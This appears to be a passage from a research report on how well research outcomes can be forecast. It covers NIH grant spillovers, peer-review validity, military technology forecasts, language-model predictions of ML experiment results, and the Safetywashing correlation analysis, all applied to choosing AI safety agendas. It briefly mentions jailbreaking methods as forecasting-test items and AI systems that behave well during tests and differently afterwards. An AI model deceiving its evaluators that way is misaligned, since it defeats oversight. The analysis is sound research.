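A more basic problem is that investigators may expect findings in categories their grant abstracts don't mention. An oncologist who proposes to study breast cancer may expect to learn something about ovarian cancer. Aslan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest asking the investigators. They also dropped grants that produced no papers, or none that they could categorise, so their rates leave out projects that failed.

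#### Basic, applied and targeted grants

If Vannevar Bush was right about basic research, it should produce findings outside its original topic more often than applied research does. Aslan and colleagues found slight support for this. After they adjusted for grant size and type, the share of a paper's categories that were unexpected was 3 to 4 percentage points lower for disease-focused grants than for others, and 1 to 2 points lower for clinical grants. But papers from clinical grants were 2 to 3 points more likely to have at least one unexpected category.

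The NIH sometimes sets money aside for a narrow topic and asks for applications. Papers from these targeted grants were 4 to 5 points more likely to have an unexpected category than papers from grants that investigators had proposed themselves, the opposite of what supporters of targeting would expect. One possible reason is that researchers describe their work to fit the call and then carry on with what they were already doing. A difference of a few points on a base of 58% or 70% is little help in choosing projects, because knowing that a project is basic or applied, or that a funder specified its topic, hardly changes the forecast of where it will lead.

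The results also don't support the claim that the bypaths are more important. When Aslan and colleagues looked only at the most cited 10%, 5% or 1% of papers, their main figures changed by at most 1.4%. Papers that stray from their grants are not concentrated among the most cited, though they may be more valuable in some way that citations don't capture.

### Patents outside the funded disease

In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) followed NIH money one stage beyond papers on unplanned topics, to the patents of drug and biotechnology companies, which are closer to a use of the research. They tried to estimate how many of those patents would not have existed without the money.

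Azoulay and colleagues used the way the NIH makes awards to study how its funding affects patenting by companies. Each institute funds applications in rank order until its budget runs out, and near the cutoff they found no detectable relationship between an application's rank and the papers and patents that followed. By luck, some research areas have more applications just above the cutoff than just below it, so they receive a windfall. The researchers compared patenting in areas with larger and smaller windfalls. An extra $10 million led to about 2.7 more company patents in related areas, even after allowing for research that companies would otherwise have done.

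The same $10 million produced an estimated 1.4 patents for the disease it was meant for and 2.2 for other diseases. These don't add up to the overall estimate of 2.7 because each figure was estimated separately and imprecisely. A second method, which didn't rely on windfalls, gave 2.7 patents for the same disease and 2.3 for others. So an estimated 46% to 61% of the extra patents were for diseases other than the funded one.

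Like the grant categories, "outside" is an administrative label. Azoulay and colleagues treated each NIH institute as representing a disease, and assigned each patent to the institute that had funded the most papers cited in that patent. In their example, the National Cancer Institute funds a study of cell division in frog embryos, which may also help people who study ageing. A patent on ageing would then count as a spillover from cancer research, though the biologist who studied the frogs might not be surprised by it.

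Azoulay and colleagues also found a hint that NIH officials do not direct money to areas that are about to produce patents. If they did, the apparent effect of funding should have shrunk once the analysis allowed for differences between diseases, fields and years. The estimate for patents that directly cited NIH research stayed between 2.2 and 2.6 per $10 million under all of these adjustments. One explanation they offer is that the NIH may be unable to predict which areas have more potential. It may also not be trying to, since it has reasons to fund research other than company patents.

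Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones (2017) measured the distance between papers and patents across all of science. A paper that a patent cites is one step away, a paper cited only by that paper is two steps away, and so on. *Beyond Patents*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that 80% of research articles with at least one citation linked forward to a later patent, and 61% of patents linked back to an article. The typical distance was two to four steps.

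The 80% figure is weaker evidence of usefulness than it seems. If ten later papers cite each paper, four steps lead to 10,000 papers, and patents would very likely cite at least one of them. Direct links are much rarer. *Deep forecasting of translational impact in medical research* (Nelson, Gray and colleagues, 2022) examined 43.3 million medical papers published between 1990 and 2019. Of the 17.1 million that other papers had cited, patents had directly cited 5.6%, and clinical guidelines or policy documents had cited 0.1%. The distances Ahmadpoor and Jones measured do suggest that an author who tries to foresee a paper's uses usually has to foresee several other people's papers first. They don't measure how surprising those uses were, because Ahmadpoor and Jones had no record of what anyone expected.

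### Forecasts made after publication

Forecasting becomes easier once other scientists have reacted to a paper. In *Predicting translational progress in biomedical research*, Hutchins, Davis and colleagues (2019) tried to predict whether any clinical trial or guideline would eventually cite a given paper. They first measured base rates by following papers for 20 years after publication. Trials or guidelines cited 30.4% of the papers whose subject labels were all about humans, and 14.1% of the papers with no human labels, which the researchers call fundamental. The highest rate, 38%, was for papers mostly but not entirely about humans.

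By this measure, a human-focused paper is about twice as likely to be useful as a fundamental one. The measure is lenient, since most ideas that reach a trial don't go on to improve anyone's health, and it favours papers that were close to clinical use from the start. But it also captures basic discoveries. Only one Nobel Prize in medicine awarded from 1995 to 2018, the one for circadian rhythms, was based on key papers that no trial or guideline had cited.

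Hutchins and colleagues then trained a machine-learning model on information available two years after a paper's publication, namely how often it had been cited and the topics of both the paper and those citing it. The model correctly predicted whether a paper would eventually receive a clinical citation 84% of the time, but if 19% of papers receive one, always predicting "no" would be right 81% of the time. The model's F1 score of 0.56 is a better guide. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that were correct with the share of clinically cited papers that the model found, so a model that scored 56% on both would have an F1 of 0.56. Picking papers at random would be correct 19% of the time, so the model was about three times as good as chance at finding clinically cited papers.

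Most of the model's skill came from how other scientists reacted to a paper. With all the later citations, the F1 score rose to 0.68. With only the paper's own subject labels, it was between 0.08 and 0.36, depending on how detailed the labels were. The model was also more accurate than 985 expert ratings of published papers (81% against 69%). But the experts had answered a different question, whether the results could substantially improve human health, so the comparison is weak evidence about their judgement.

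*Science quality and the value of inventions* (Poege et al., 2019) found a similar pattern outside medicine. Across disciplines, patents were far more likely to cite papers that other scientists had cited heavily.

Nelson and colleagues found a paper's content more useful for prediction than Hutchins and colleagues did. They trained neural networks to predict which papers would appear in patents, guidelines or policy documents. They measured how often a network ranked a randomly chosen paper that appeared in one above a randomly chosen paper that did not. Guessing would score 50%. Citation rates alone scored about 76%. The title and abstract alone scored 89% for guidelines and policy documents and 82% for patents, and adding details such as the journal and authors raised both to about 92%. Networks trained on papers up to 2013 did about as well on papers from later years. The results probably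 differ from those of Hutchins and colleagues because an abstract contains much more information than a few subject labels.

Even a network that scores 92% would raise many false alarms when the outcome is rare. It could catch about 84% of the papers with that outcome while wrongly flagging 16% of the rest. If patents cite 5.6% of papers, about one in four of the papers it flags would be cited by a patent. If guidelines cite 0.1%, about one in 190 would be cited by a guideline.

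Part of the skill may also come from telling fields apart. Patents draw heavily on pharmacology, and policy documents on tobacco research, so recognising a paper's subject already helps. Nelson and colleagues got good results within each of the eight largest fields, but those fields are broad. *What predicts citation counts and translational impact in headache research?* reports similar predictions for 8,600 papers from three headache journals. The best model scored only 71% for guidelines and policy documents, though it had far fewer papers to learn from, which may explain some of the drop. A funder comparing two interpretability proposals faces a task more like prediction within headache research than prediction across all of medicine.

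The funder also has to forecast earlier, from a proposal, which can't describe results the way an abstract does. Waiting for the results and the first citations would improve the forecast, but by then a method that makes AI systems more capable is already public.

### Harmful surprises and the comparison with AI

The studies measure different kinds of surprise against different substitutes for a forecast, so their rates can't be averaged into one figure.

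| Study | What stands in for the forecast | Kind of surprise | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues | A promised treatment | Result | 95% without a licence after about 20 years |
| Aslan and colleagues | The grant's categories | Use, judged by topic | 58–70% partly unexpected, 11–13% wholly |
| Azoulay and colleagues | The funding institute's disease | Use | 46–61% of extra patents |
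| Hutchins and colleagues | A model's prediction two years after publication | Result, judged by clinical citation | 16% of predictions wrong |

None of these studies measured whether research expected to help did harm instead, or the reverse, though that is the central question for differential technological development. They counted treatments, papers, patents and citations, and treated each as a benefit or at least as neutral. For example, anthrax is one of the NIH's categories, so if a grant on another infection led to a paper on anthrax, Aslan and colleagues would record the same unexpected category whether the paper described a vaccine or showed how to make anthrax more dangerous.

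This makes it hard to estimate q, the chance of an unforeseen capability gain, from these rates. Suppose that 13% of an agenda's papers fall wholly outside their planned topic, as in medicine, and that one in ten of those gives AI capabilities a large boost. Each paper then has a 1.3% chance of giving such a boost, and an agenda of 50 papers has about a 48% chance of producing at least one, if the papers are independent. If only one in a thousand off-topic papers gives a boost, the chance for the whole agenda is below 1%. The invented project in the first section broke even at a q of 40%, or at 5% if the capability gain came whether or not the project succeeded. By either threshold, the agenda is harmful under the first assumption and safe under the second. The medical studies don't show which assumption is closer to the truth, because they don't measure how often off-topic papers give AI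 capabilities a large boost.

The example also shows why a rate per paper can mislead someone choosing among agendas. An agenda consists of many papers, so a surprise in at least one can be likely even if the chance in each is small.

Medicine may be a poor guide to AI in other ways. Many treatments fail because people respond differently from laboratory animals, whereas alignment researchers can often test a method on the kind of system it is meant for. Unexpected results should therefore be less common in AI, at least while new systems resemble the ones tested. Unexpected uses may be more common, because a drug for one disease usually does nothing for most others, while a better way of training a language model can improve its performance on many tasks.

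AI safety research also reaches use by a different path from medical research. In the sample that Nelson and colleagues studied, papers that appeared in a patent did so after 4.7 years on average. A new drug must then pass trials and be licensed, so regulators have a chance to stop a harmful one. A developer who finds that a safety method makes models more capable can usually use it without anyone's approval.

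## Tests of people and language models who predict research results

The studies that followed medical research forward had no written forecasts to check, but grant reviewers produce something close to one whenever they score an application. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) describes how three reviewers at the NIH read each application in depth and a committee discusses roughly the better half. The committee's scores are converted to a percentile, the share of applications that scored as well or better, so a lower percentile is better. Once a project has run, researchers can compare its score with the papers, citations and patents that came from it.

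### Grant reviewers

In 2015, Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared reviewers' scores with later outcomes for more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a review of how funders choose projects, they found that a score one standard deviation worse (about ten points) was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer patents. The relationship held among applicants with similar publication records, past grants and institutions, so the reviewers were apparently not just rewarding strong CVs.

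*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the same data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It covered only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now funds few applications outside that range. Within that range, the score explained about 1% of the variation in citations. When one grant is picked at random from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant has the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Only grants with scores of 2 or better clearly earned more citations than the rest. Of the 1,987 grants with a score of zero, the best possible, 17% produced no citations.

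The two results are compatible, partly because two groups can have clearly different averages even when the values within them overlap almost completely. In Fang and colleagues' data, a ten-point difference in score went with a difference of about 96 citations on average, but a prediction based on the score alone typically missed a grant's actual total by about 600. A difference of 96 citations is easy to detect across 100,000 grants but hard to notice when comparing two.

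The other reason is restricted range. A correlation shrinks when everyone left in the sample has similar scores, even if the test is just as good. In an example from Lindner and Nakamura, scores on a screening test for trainee pilots correlated at 0.64 with success in training, but at only 0.18 among the 13% of applicants with the best scores. The NIH data have the same problem. In 2007 and 2008 the NIH funded 17% of new applications for its standard research grant, and 97% of the funded ones had scores of 30 or better. Fang and colleagues narrowed the range further by dropping every grant with a score worse than 20.

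The correlation between score and citations in their sample was about 0.09. The scores had a standard deviation of 5.6 points, compared with about 29 for percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. As a rough estimate, the textbook correction for this restricted range would raise the correlation to about 0.4. That is probably too high, because the correction assumes that citations fall by the same number with each extra point all the way down the list. At nearly ten citations per point, an average grant would have none by a score of about 40. Still, reviewers may be quite good at rejecting the worst applications even if they can barely rank the best.

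That skill is little help near the cutoff, where funders make their hardest choices. The cutoff usually falls between the 10th and 20th percentiles, where the scores are almost uninformative. Azoulay and colleagues found the same in a study of company patents.

Lindner and Nakamura doubt that any study of funded grants can settle how well reviewers predict. NIH officials chose about 15% of the funded projects out of score order, and they often negotiated changes to a project after the review, so reviewers had often scored a different plan from the one carried out. Citations are also a poor measure of scientific value. A proper test would fund applications at random from the whole range of scores. Both worked for the NIH office that runs the reviews, so they had a reason to discount unfavourable results, but their objections apply to favourable results too.

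Reviewers may also be biased against risky projects. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examined which projects won renewal across 103,164 periods of NIH funding. It measured risk in four ways, including whether a project's papers disrupted earlier work and whether the investigator had moved away from familiar topics. The riskiest tenth of projects won renewal between 4 and 11 percentage points less often than the safest tenth, depending on the measure. Among renewed projects, the riskier ones produced papers that patents cited more often. We would expect this if reviewers set a higher bar for risky work, but it doesn't show that the bar is too high. Delaney and colleagues advised safety funders to back long shots, which a panel that behaves like the NIH's would be less likely to fund.

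### Long-range technology forecasts

Technology forecasts can turn out right or wrong, unlike reviewers' scores, which don't predict events. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about ground warfare in or around 2020. The sources were a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book on the science of future weapons, an Army project and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the forecasts. They counted a forecast as entirely true if anyone in the world had built and qualified a working system, put one on sale, or used one, even experimentally.

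The average score was 0.76. The judges could give partial credit, and most gave half credit to the forecast that a combat aircraft would use tilting rotors. Kott and Perconti report that 81% of the forecasts earned at least half credit, and that 89% pointed to a line of research that had advanced and was still active. That last measure is weak, since a forecast could meet it even if the predicted weapon didn't exist.

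These rates depend heavily on the scoring rule. Kott and Perconti cite a study by Fye and colleagues, who counted a forecast as correct only if the technology arrived close to the predicted year. By that rule, 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, as did 14% of longer ones. Kott and Perconti accepted any arrival date up to 2020. They left out vague statements and removed the caveats from hedged ones, so that "possible, if research goes well" became a flat prediction. Leaving out vague statements probably raised the score, while removing caveats probably lowered it. Some forecasts on their list contradict each other. One writer expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, and another said that no ground or air platform would have one.

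Most importantly, the study lacks a simple forecaster for comparison, such as one who predicts that every weapon already under development will eventually work. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the 0.76 reflects foresight. The authors were also the chief scientist and the director of the Army's main research laboratory, and they conclude that such forecasts can help managers choose long-term research.

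Forecasts about sensing, computing and communications averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. An earlier study of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 found a similar gap, and its author suggested that steady trends in the cost and power of computers had made them easier to predict. The same may be true of how capable AI systems will be in general, but these results are weaker evidence that anyone can predict which research method will contribute to that trend.

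Kott and Perconti did not count new technologies that no one had forecast. They consider this a deeper limitation than the problems of judging forecasts, and say that missing a technology is just as serious as predicting one that never comes. This is the central problem for someone choosing among alignment agendas, because they can't tell from a list of forecasts that came true how often unforeseen capability gains occur.

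Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, have underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve on benchmarks. Those forecasts were about the whole field's progress, so they can't show whether anyone foresaw how much a particular line of research would contribute to it.

### Which of two ideas will win

Individual AI experiments make better tests because they are quick and can be scored on benchmarks. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave forecasters descriptions of two ideas with the same goal, such as two methods of jailbreaking a model (getting around its safety training), and asked which would win on more of a set of benchmarks. Both ideas in a pair had results in the same published paper, which kept the comparison fair. The researchers trained the language model GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older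 pairs and gave it a literature search tool. It then picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 test pairs, each of which included at least one idea newer than anything in the model's original training data.

The comparison between the trained model and people used 45 difficult pairs on five topics in language research. For each topic, five researchers with relevant experience made predictions, spending an average of nine minutes on each. The majority vote of the five was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained model was right on 29 (64.4%).

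With 45 pairs, the standard error of each score is about 7.5 percentage points, so the model's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 50% to 78%, and the panels' from 34% to 64%. The gap is seven pairs, or about one and a half standard errors of the difference. Since the panels and the model answered the same questions, a more exact test uses only the pairs where one was right and the other wrong. The gap would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if there were nine or fewer such pairs. There would be about 22 if the model's errors were unrelated to the panels'. The result is therefore only suggestive evidence that the model is better than experts, but it is firmer evidence that quick expert judgement is not very accurate on difficult pairs.

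Wen and colleagues also picked the best researcher on each topic, and these five scored 60.0% overall. The paper describes this as a ceiling for human performance, but the five were chosen by their scores on the same 45 pairs. If five people each guessed nine pairs by tossing a coin, the highest scorer would get about 69% right on average. The experts' guesses were somewhat more alike than independent coin tosses, which would lower that figure. Even so, 60% is no evidence that any of them had skill.

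The test was harder for the model in one respect, because it received each pair twice, in opposite orders, and got credit only if it chose the right idea both times. Random guessing would score 25% under this rule, or 50% if the guesser always chose the same idea both times. GPT-4.1 scored about 52% before the extra training, so it may already have had a little skill.

A more serious worry is that the model could score well by recognising which idea the paper was promoting, because researchers usually publish a new method when it beats the older ones. Wen and colleagues tested for such shortcuts and found that the model's accuracy barely depended on which idea was newer. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't lead the model to choose them. But when the winning idea was the less specialised of the two, accuracy fell from 81% to 62%. Wen and colleagues accept that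 the model may still rely on misleading cues.

They therefore tested it on unpublished ideas for better ways of prompting language models. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea, and the model predicted whether the new idea would beat its baseline. It was right on 21 of 33 pairs, or 63.6%, with a standard error of more than 8 points. New ideas often fail, so a forecaster who always chose the baseline might also have done well.

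For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang recruited 43 researchers to carry out research ideas from either human experts or a language model. Reviewers then rated the finished projects without knowing where the ideas had come from. The language model's ideas had been rated higher as proposals, but their ratings fell more than those of the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. A funder choosing from the written proposals would therefore have favoured the language model's ideas for advantages that disappeared once the ideas were carried out.

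In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained much smaller models on a similar task. They took 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and asked which idea in each pair would score higher on a particular benchmark. Their best small model was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which had no special training for the task.

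The test ideas came from the same years as the training ideas, so the test did not quite measure forecasting. Leaderboard scores also rise over time, so a model can do well by recognising which method is newer. Most of the trained models did favour newer ideas on the easiest pairs. One version, trained to explain its answers, sometimes justified a choice by calling an idea more recent when neither description had a date. On newer pairs from outside language research, the small model's accuracy dropped to 46%, the same as GPT-5's.

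| Test | Pairs | Trained model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, full test | 1,585 | 77% | GPT-4.1 before training, about 52% |
| Wen and colleagues, difficult pairs | 45 | 64% | Expert panels, 49% |
| Wen and colleagues, unpublished ideas | 33 | 64% | None |
| Mule and colleagues, same years as training | 869 | 77% | GPT-5, 61% |
| Mule and colleagues, newer and outside language | 705 | 46% | GPT-5, 46% |

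Mule and colleagues also tested their models on pairs from Wen and colleagues, and the best version scored 67.5%. They compare this with GPT-4.1, which scored 51% without special training. Wen and colleagues' own trained model is a fairer comparison, and it scored 77%. In both studies, a model did best on material that resembled its training data, which is a disadvantage for anyone who wants a forecast about a new alignment agenda.

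### How large the effect will be

A funder also needs to know the size of an effect, which a choice between two ideas doesn't show. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) showed five recent language models a working program, its score and a proposed change, and asked them to predict the new score. The test covered 269 changes across eight small tasks, such as estimating taxi fares and identifying dog breeds. Language models had proposed all the changes, half of them when asked for a plausible idea that would make the score worse.

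The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction of the change right 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for 49% of the variance in the results. The figures for the weakest, Kimi K3, were 69% and 13%. Accuracy varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions accounted for 94% of the variance in a task about toxic comments and 39% in one about dog breeds. In one dog-breed experiment, another model proposed much stronger regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple, and predicted that it would lower the score. Opus 5.5 also predicted a large drop, but the score rose by almost as much as Opus 5.5 had predicted it would fall.

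Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2. Any forecaster with incomplete information will show this pattern, because the most extreme results are partly due to luck or to causes nobody could see. But in the same data, when Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of one standard deviation, the actual improvement averaged about 0.8, so its predictions were, if anything, slightly too large. Funders can roughly trust an honest estimate of a method's effect, but the methods that turn out to have the largest effects will mostly be ones whose effects were underestimated.

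Records of similar experiments improve language models' forecasts considerably. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, used 2,653 records of experiments on training and running language models. They measured how well the predicted ranking of new experiments matched the real one, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.51 across five research settings without records and 0.77 with records from the same setting. Records from other settings helped less, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate test.

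In one of the settings, having records mattered more than which model made the forecast. Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models, and the weakest model with records did slightly better than the strongest without them. Making Opus 5 reason for longer had little effect. Medical forecasts also improved once a paper had received its first citations. A funder may have many earlier results to learn from when judging an established agenda, but will have few or none for the first proposals in a new one.

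In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether good forecasts lead to good research. They gave language models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems and a fixed amount of computing time. Each model or expert chose the experiments, and a separate AI system wrote the code. Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempt with less than half the computing time, though its advantage could be anywhere from 1.15-fold to 4.4-fold. The researchers also asked models to predict the score of the next experiment. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the smallest error that random variation would allow.

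The experts were still better at judging whether a result could be due to chance. The strongest of them began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the leading models, rarely repeated an experiment.

Forecasting is harder in the natural sciences. *SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark of 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, reports accuracies of 14% to 26% for language models and about 20% for human experts. But the experts could tell which outcomes they were more likely to predict correctly. Their accuracy was about 5% on questions they considered unpredictable without doing the experiment, and about 80% on those they considered most predictable. If alignment researchers can do this too, a funder would learn more by also asking them how predictable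 a result is.

### What benchmark forecasts leave out

These tests mostly concern the first of the four questions in a funder's forecast, whether the work will succeed. The funder can also learn something about the size of the effect from a benchmark score. In none of the tests did forecasters predict whether developers would adopt a method, what else they would use it for, or whether another group would soon have found it anyway. Better forecasts of success alone can't make a harmful project beneficial.

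In an example from Wen and colleagues, a forecaster might correctly predict that one jailbreaking method will succeed more often than another. The stronger method could help developers find and fix weaknesses, or it could help criminals get dangerous instructions from a model. The benchmark result would be the same in both cases. Alignment was one of the five topics in the test with human experts, but the experts were still asked which idea would score higher.

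The time between forecast and outcome is also short. Bansal and colleagues stopped every run after 15 minutes, and an attempt at a problem in *TasteVal* could take at most 120 hours. Wen and colleagues looked further ahead, but only to the results in the paper that introduced each method. An unexpected use, or an effect opposite to the one expected, would appear later, when other people use the method.

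Safety research also often lacks a trustworthy score. Jaffe and Sherburn tried to imitate this by hiding the scoring method on four of their problems, so that the two models they tested had to work out what counted as progress. The models' efficiency fell by half or slightly more. The drop was in the expected direction, but with only four problems it was not statistically significant. Someone working on deception in AI systems faces a harder version of the problem, because the system may behave well during the test and differently afterwards.

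The research in these tests was mostly conventional. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component new to the literature. Most of the human submissions also combined known methods. Predicting how known methods will work together is useful, but a forecast about a new research agenda may depend on methods that don't exist yet.

A more relevant test would be easy to design. Forecasters would read a proposed safety method and predict how much it will change a model's scores on safety and general ability, before anyone runs the experiment. Repeating this for a few hundred methods would show how often forecasters are wrong about which score will improve more, at least for effects that benchmarks can measure. The test would miss later uses of the methods but would measure some of the capability gains that proposers overlook.

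Better forecasting could itself benefit capabilities more than safety. Wang and colleagues note that it could speed up either safety or capability research, and could give an advantage to organisations with large archives of past experiments. Capability researchers at the leading companies have such archives and clear scores to predict, so they may benefit first.

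## Measurements of whether safety and capability scores move together

Once a model exists, researchers can measure its safety and capability instead of forecasting them. Some hope to use these measurements to choose which safety problems to work on. If a safety score has risen whenever models became more capable, it may rise again in the next generation without any help from safety researchers. If it hasn't, the problem it measures is more likely to need separate work.

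### Safety gains beyond ordinary progress

Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to show that a new method improves the balance between safety and capability, meaning that it improves safety by more than ordinary progress in AI would have. They suggest measuring general capability by accuracy at classifying images or reward in Atari games. More cautious researchers can look for methods that are roughly orthogonal to capability, which raise the safety score and leave capability about the same.

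Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs or behaviour unlike anything the system's operators expected. They plotted image classifiers by their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and by how well they detected anomalies. Among ordinary classifiers, the more accurate ones were also better at detecting anomalies, so a researcher who improves detection by building a more accurate classifier has only followed the existing trend. Researchers could also improve detection without changing accuracy much, and Hendrycks and Mazeika count only this as improving the balance between safety and capabilities.

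### The method of the 2024 study

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, extended this comparison from one example to dozens of safety benchmarks. Hendrycks and Mazeika were both among the authors. The title is their word for presenting capability gains as progress on safety. Their method has three steps:

1. They tested 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores in a matrix with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and rescaled each column to have mean 0 and variance 1.
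2. They found the matrix's first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. It accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the scores. Each model's capability score is the weighted sum of its rescaled results.
3. They calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the capability scores and each safety benchmark, after reversing some benchmarks so that higher always meant safer. A correlation of 100% means that both measures put the models in the same order, and −100% means that the orders are opposite.

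The table applies the method to five invented models with two capability tests. When two tests are positively correlated, the first component weights them equally, so the capability score is the sum of the two rescaled results divided by √2.

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resisting jailbreaks | Lacking weapons knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | −1.8 | 35 | 50 | 75 |
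| B | 50 | 15 | −1.1 | 45 | 80 | 70 |
| C | 60 | 35 | 0.2 | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| D | 70 | 30 | 0.5 | 60 | 60 | 65 |
| E | 80 | 60 | 2.2 | 70 | 55 | 40 |

For n models without ties, the rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The truthfulness and capability rankings are the same except that B and C are swapped, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. The same calculation gives 10% for resisting jailbreaks and −90% for lacking weapons knowledge. Ren and colleagues' reasoning implies that the first test mostly measures capability, the second measures something else, and the third measures a danger that grows with capability.

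### Results by area

Ren and colleagues report that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability. They treat correlations below 40% as low. The table shows some of their results for chat models.

| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Human preferences | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Ethics | ETHICS, moral knowledge | 82.2% |
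| Ethics | MACHIAVELLI, conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Ethics | Avoiding sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA, hard science questions | 77.7% |
| Bias | BBQ, questions with a stated answer | 76.8% |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% |
| Robustness | ANLI, misleading text | 81.5% |
| Robustness | GCG, computer-generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
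| Weapons knowledge | Biosecurity questions | −87.5% |

In Chatbot Arena, users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. In MT-Bench, a language model rates the answers. Ren and colleagues conclude that these standard tests of alignment with human preferences are very similar to capability tests. For comparison, they give the average correlation between two of their capability benchmarks, 67.5%. But a single benchmark usually correlates better with a composite score than with another single benchmark. Eleven of their 12 capability benchmarks had correlations between 80% and 90% with the composite, and the other had 61.5%. By that standard, MT-Bench is slightly less tied to capability than a typical capability test, and Chatbot Arena is clearly less so. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the differences, because the 12 benchmarks helped determine the composite, which raises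 their correlations with it.

The results in the middle of the range are also imprecise. With 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true value from about zero to nearly 70%. Eight of the models were different sizes of Qwen 1.5, so they were not independent. Even the sign of some weak correlations depended on the type of model. Ren and colleagues repeated the analysis on 27 base models, which had not been trained to chat. The correlation for the ambiguous bias questions was 30.8% among the base models but −37.3% among the chat models. The strong correlations, such as those for weapons knowledge, hardly changed.

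How researchers score a property can matter as much as which property they choose. Calibration's correlation with accuracy was 95.5% when calibration was measured by the Brier score and 20.1% when it was measured by root mean squared calibration error, another common formula. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, so both have a calibration error of zero. But the Brier score also penalises uncertainty, here by p(1 − p), where p is the model's confidence. That gives about 0.05 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, so someone comparing them by Brier score would think the more accurate model was better calibrated.

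The "around half" figure applies only to the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues collected. They left out transparency, anomaly detection and trojans (hidden behaviour planted in a model by an attacker) because these areas had no well-established benchmarks. A funder therefore can't use one half as the chance that the next agenda will turn out to be capability research.

### Whether anyone could have known in advance

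Ren and colleagues also say it was "difficult to predict ahead of time" which benchmarks would be independent of capability. If so, forecasts that depend on predicting this will often be wrong.

Their evidence comes from comparing plausible arguments with the measurements. On robustness, for example, one argument is that greater capability will solve the problem because a superintelligent system wouldn't fall for simple tricks. The opposing argument is that attackers improve along with defenders. The measurements supported each argument on some benchmarks. More capable models were better at handling misleading text but no better at resisting jailbreaks.

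This doesn't test forecasting, because nobody wrote down predictions before the measurements. Most of the arguments were also about whether an area deserves work, not how its benchmarks would correlate with capability. Ren and colleagues considered the negative correlation for weapons knowledge too obvious to discuss, and they were right. A simple rule would have done fairly well in the other areas: scores track capability when a test measures what a model knows rather than how it behaves. This rule fits the results for ethics, misconceptions and jailbreaks. Ren and colleagues notice the pattern in the ethics results but warn against relying on it without measuring, which is sensible because it is easy to find a rule that fits known results.

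They go further and call alignment theory a counterproductive guide for machine learning research. By alignment theory they mean reasoning from high-level risks, through several steps of argument, to particular research problems. They think it leads researchers to ask what would be useful for safety without asking whether the work also advances capability. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about the study, they add that they don't object to broader speculation. They credit early conceptual work with the useful idea of corrigibility, roughly a system's tendency to let people correct it or shut it down.

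Defenders of alignment theory can reply that the benchmarks don't measure what worries them. The theorist Nate Soares argues that capabilities may generalise further than alignment, so a system could stay competent in a new situation but stop pursuing the intended goal. Others distinguish what an AI can do from how easily people can direct it. Users' votes on ordinary chatbot answers provide little evidence about either concern. Ren and colleagues agree that if dangerous edge cases persist as capability grows, current alignment benchmarks miss them. Their results therefore give good reason not to use MT-Bench as a measure of alignment, but they are only weak evidence against the theorists' arguments.

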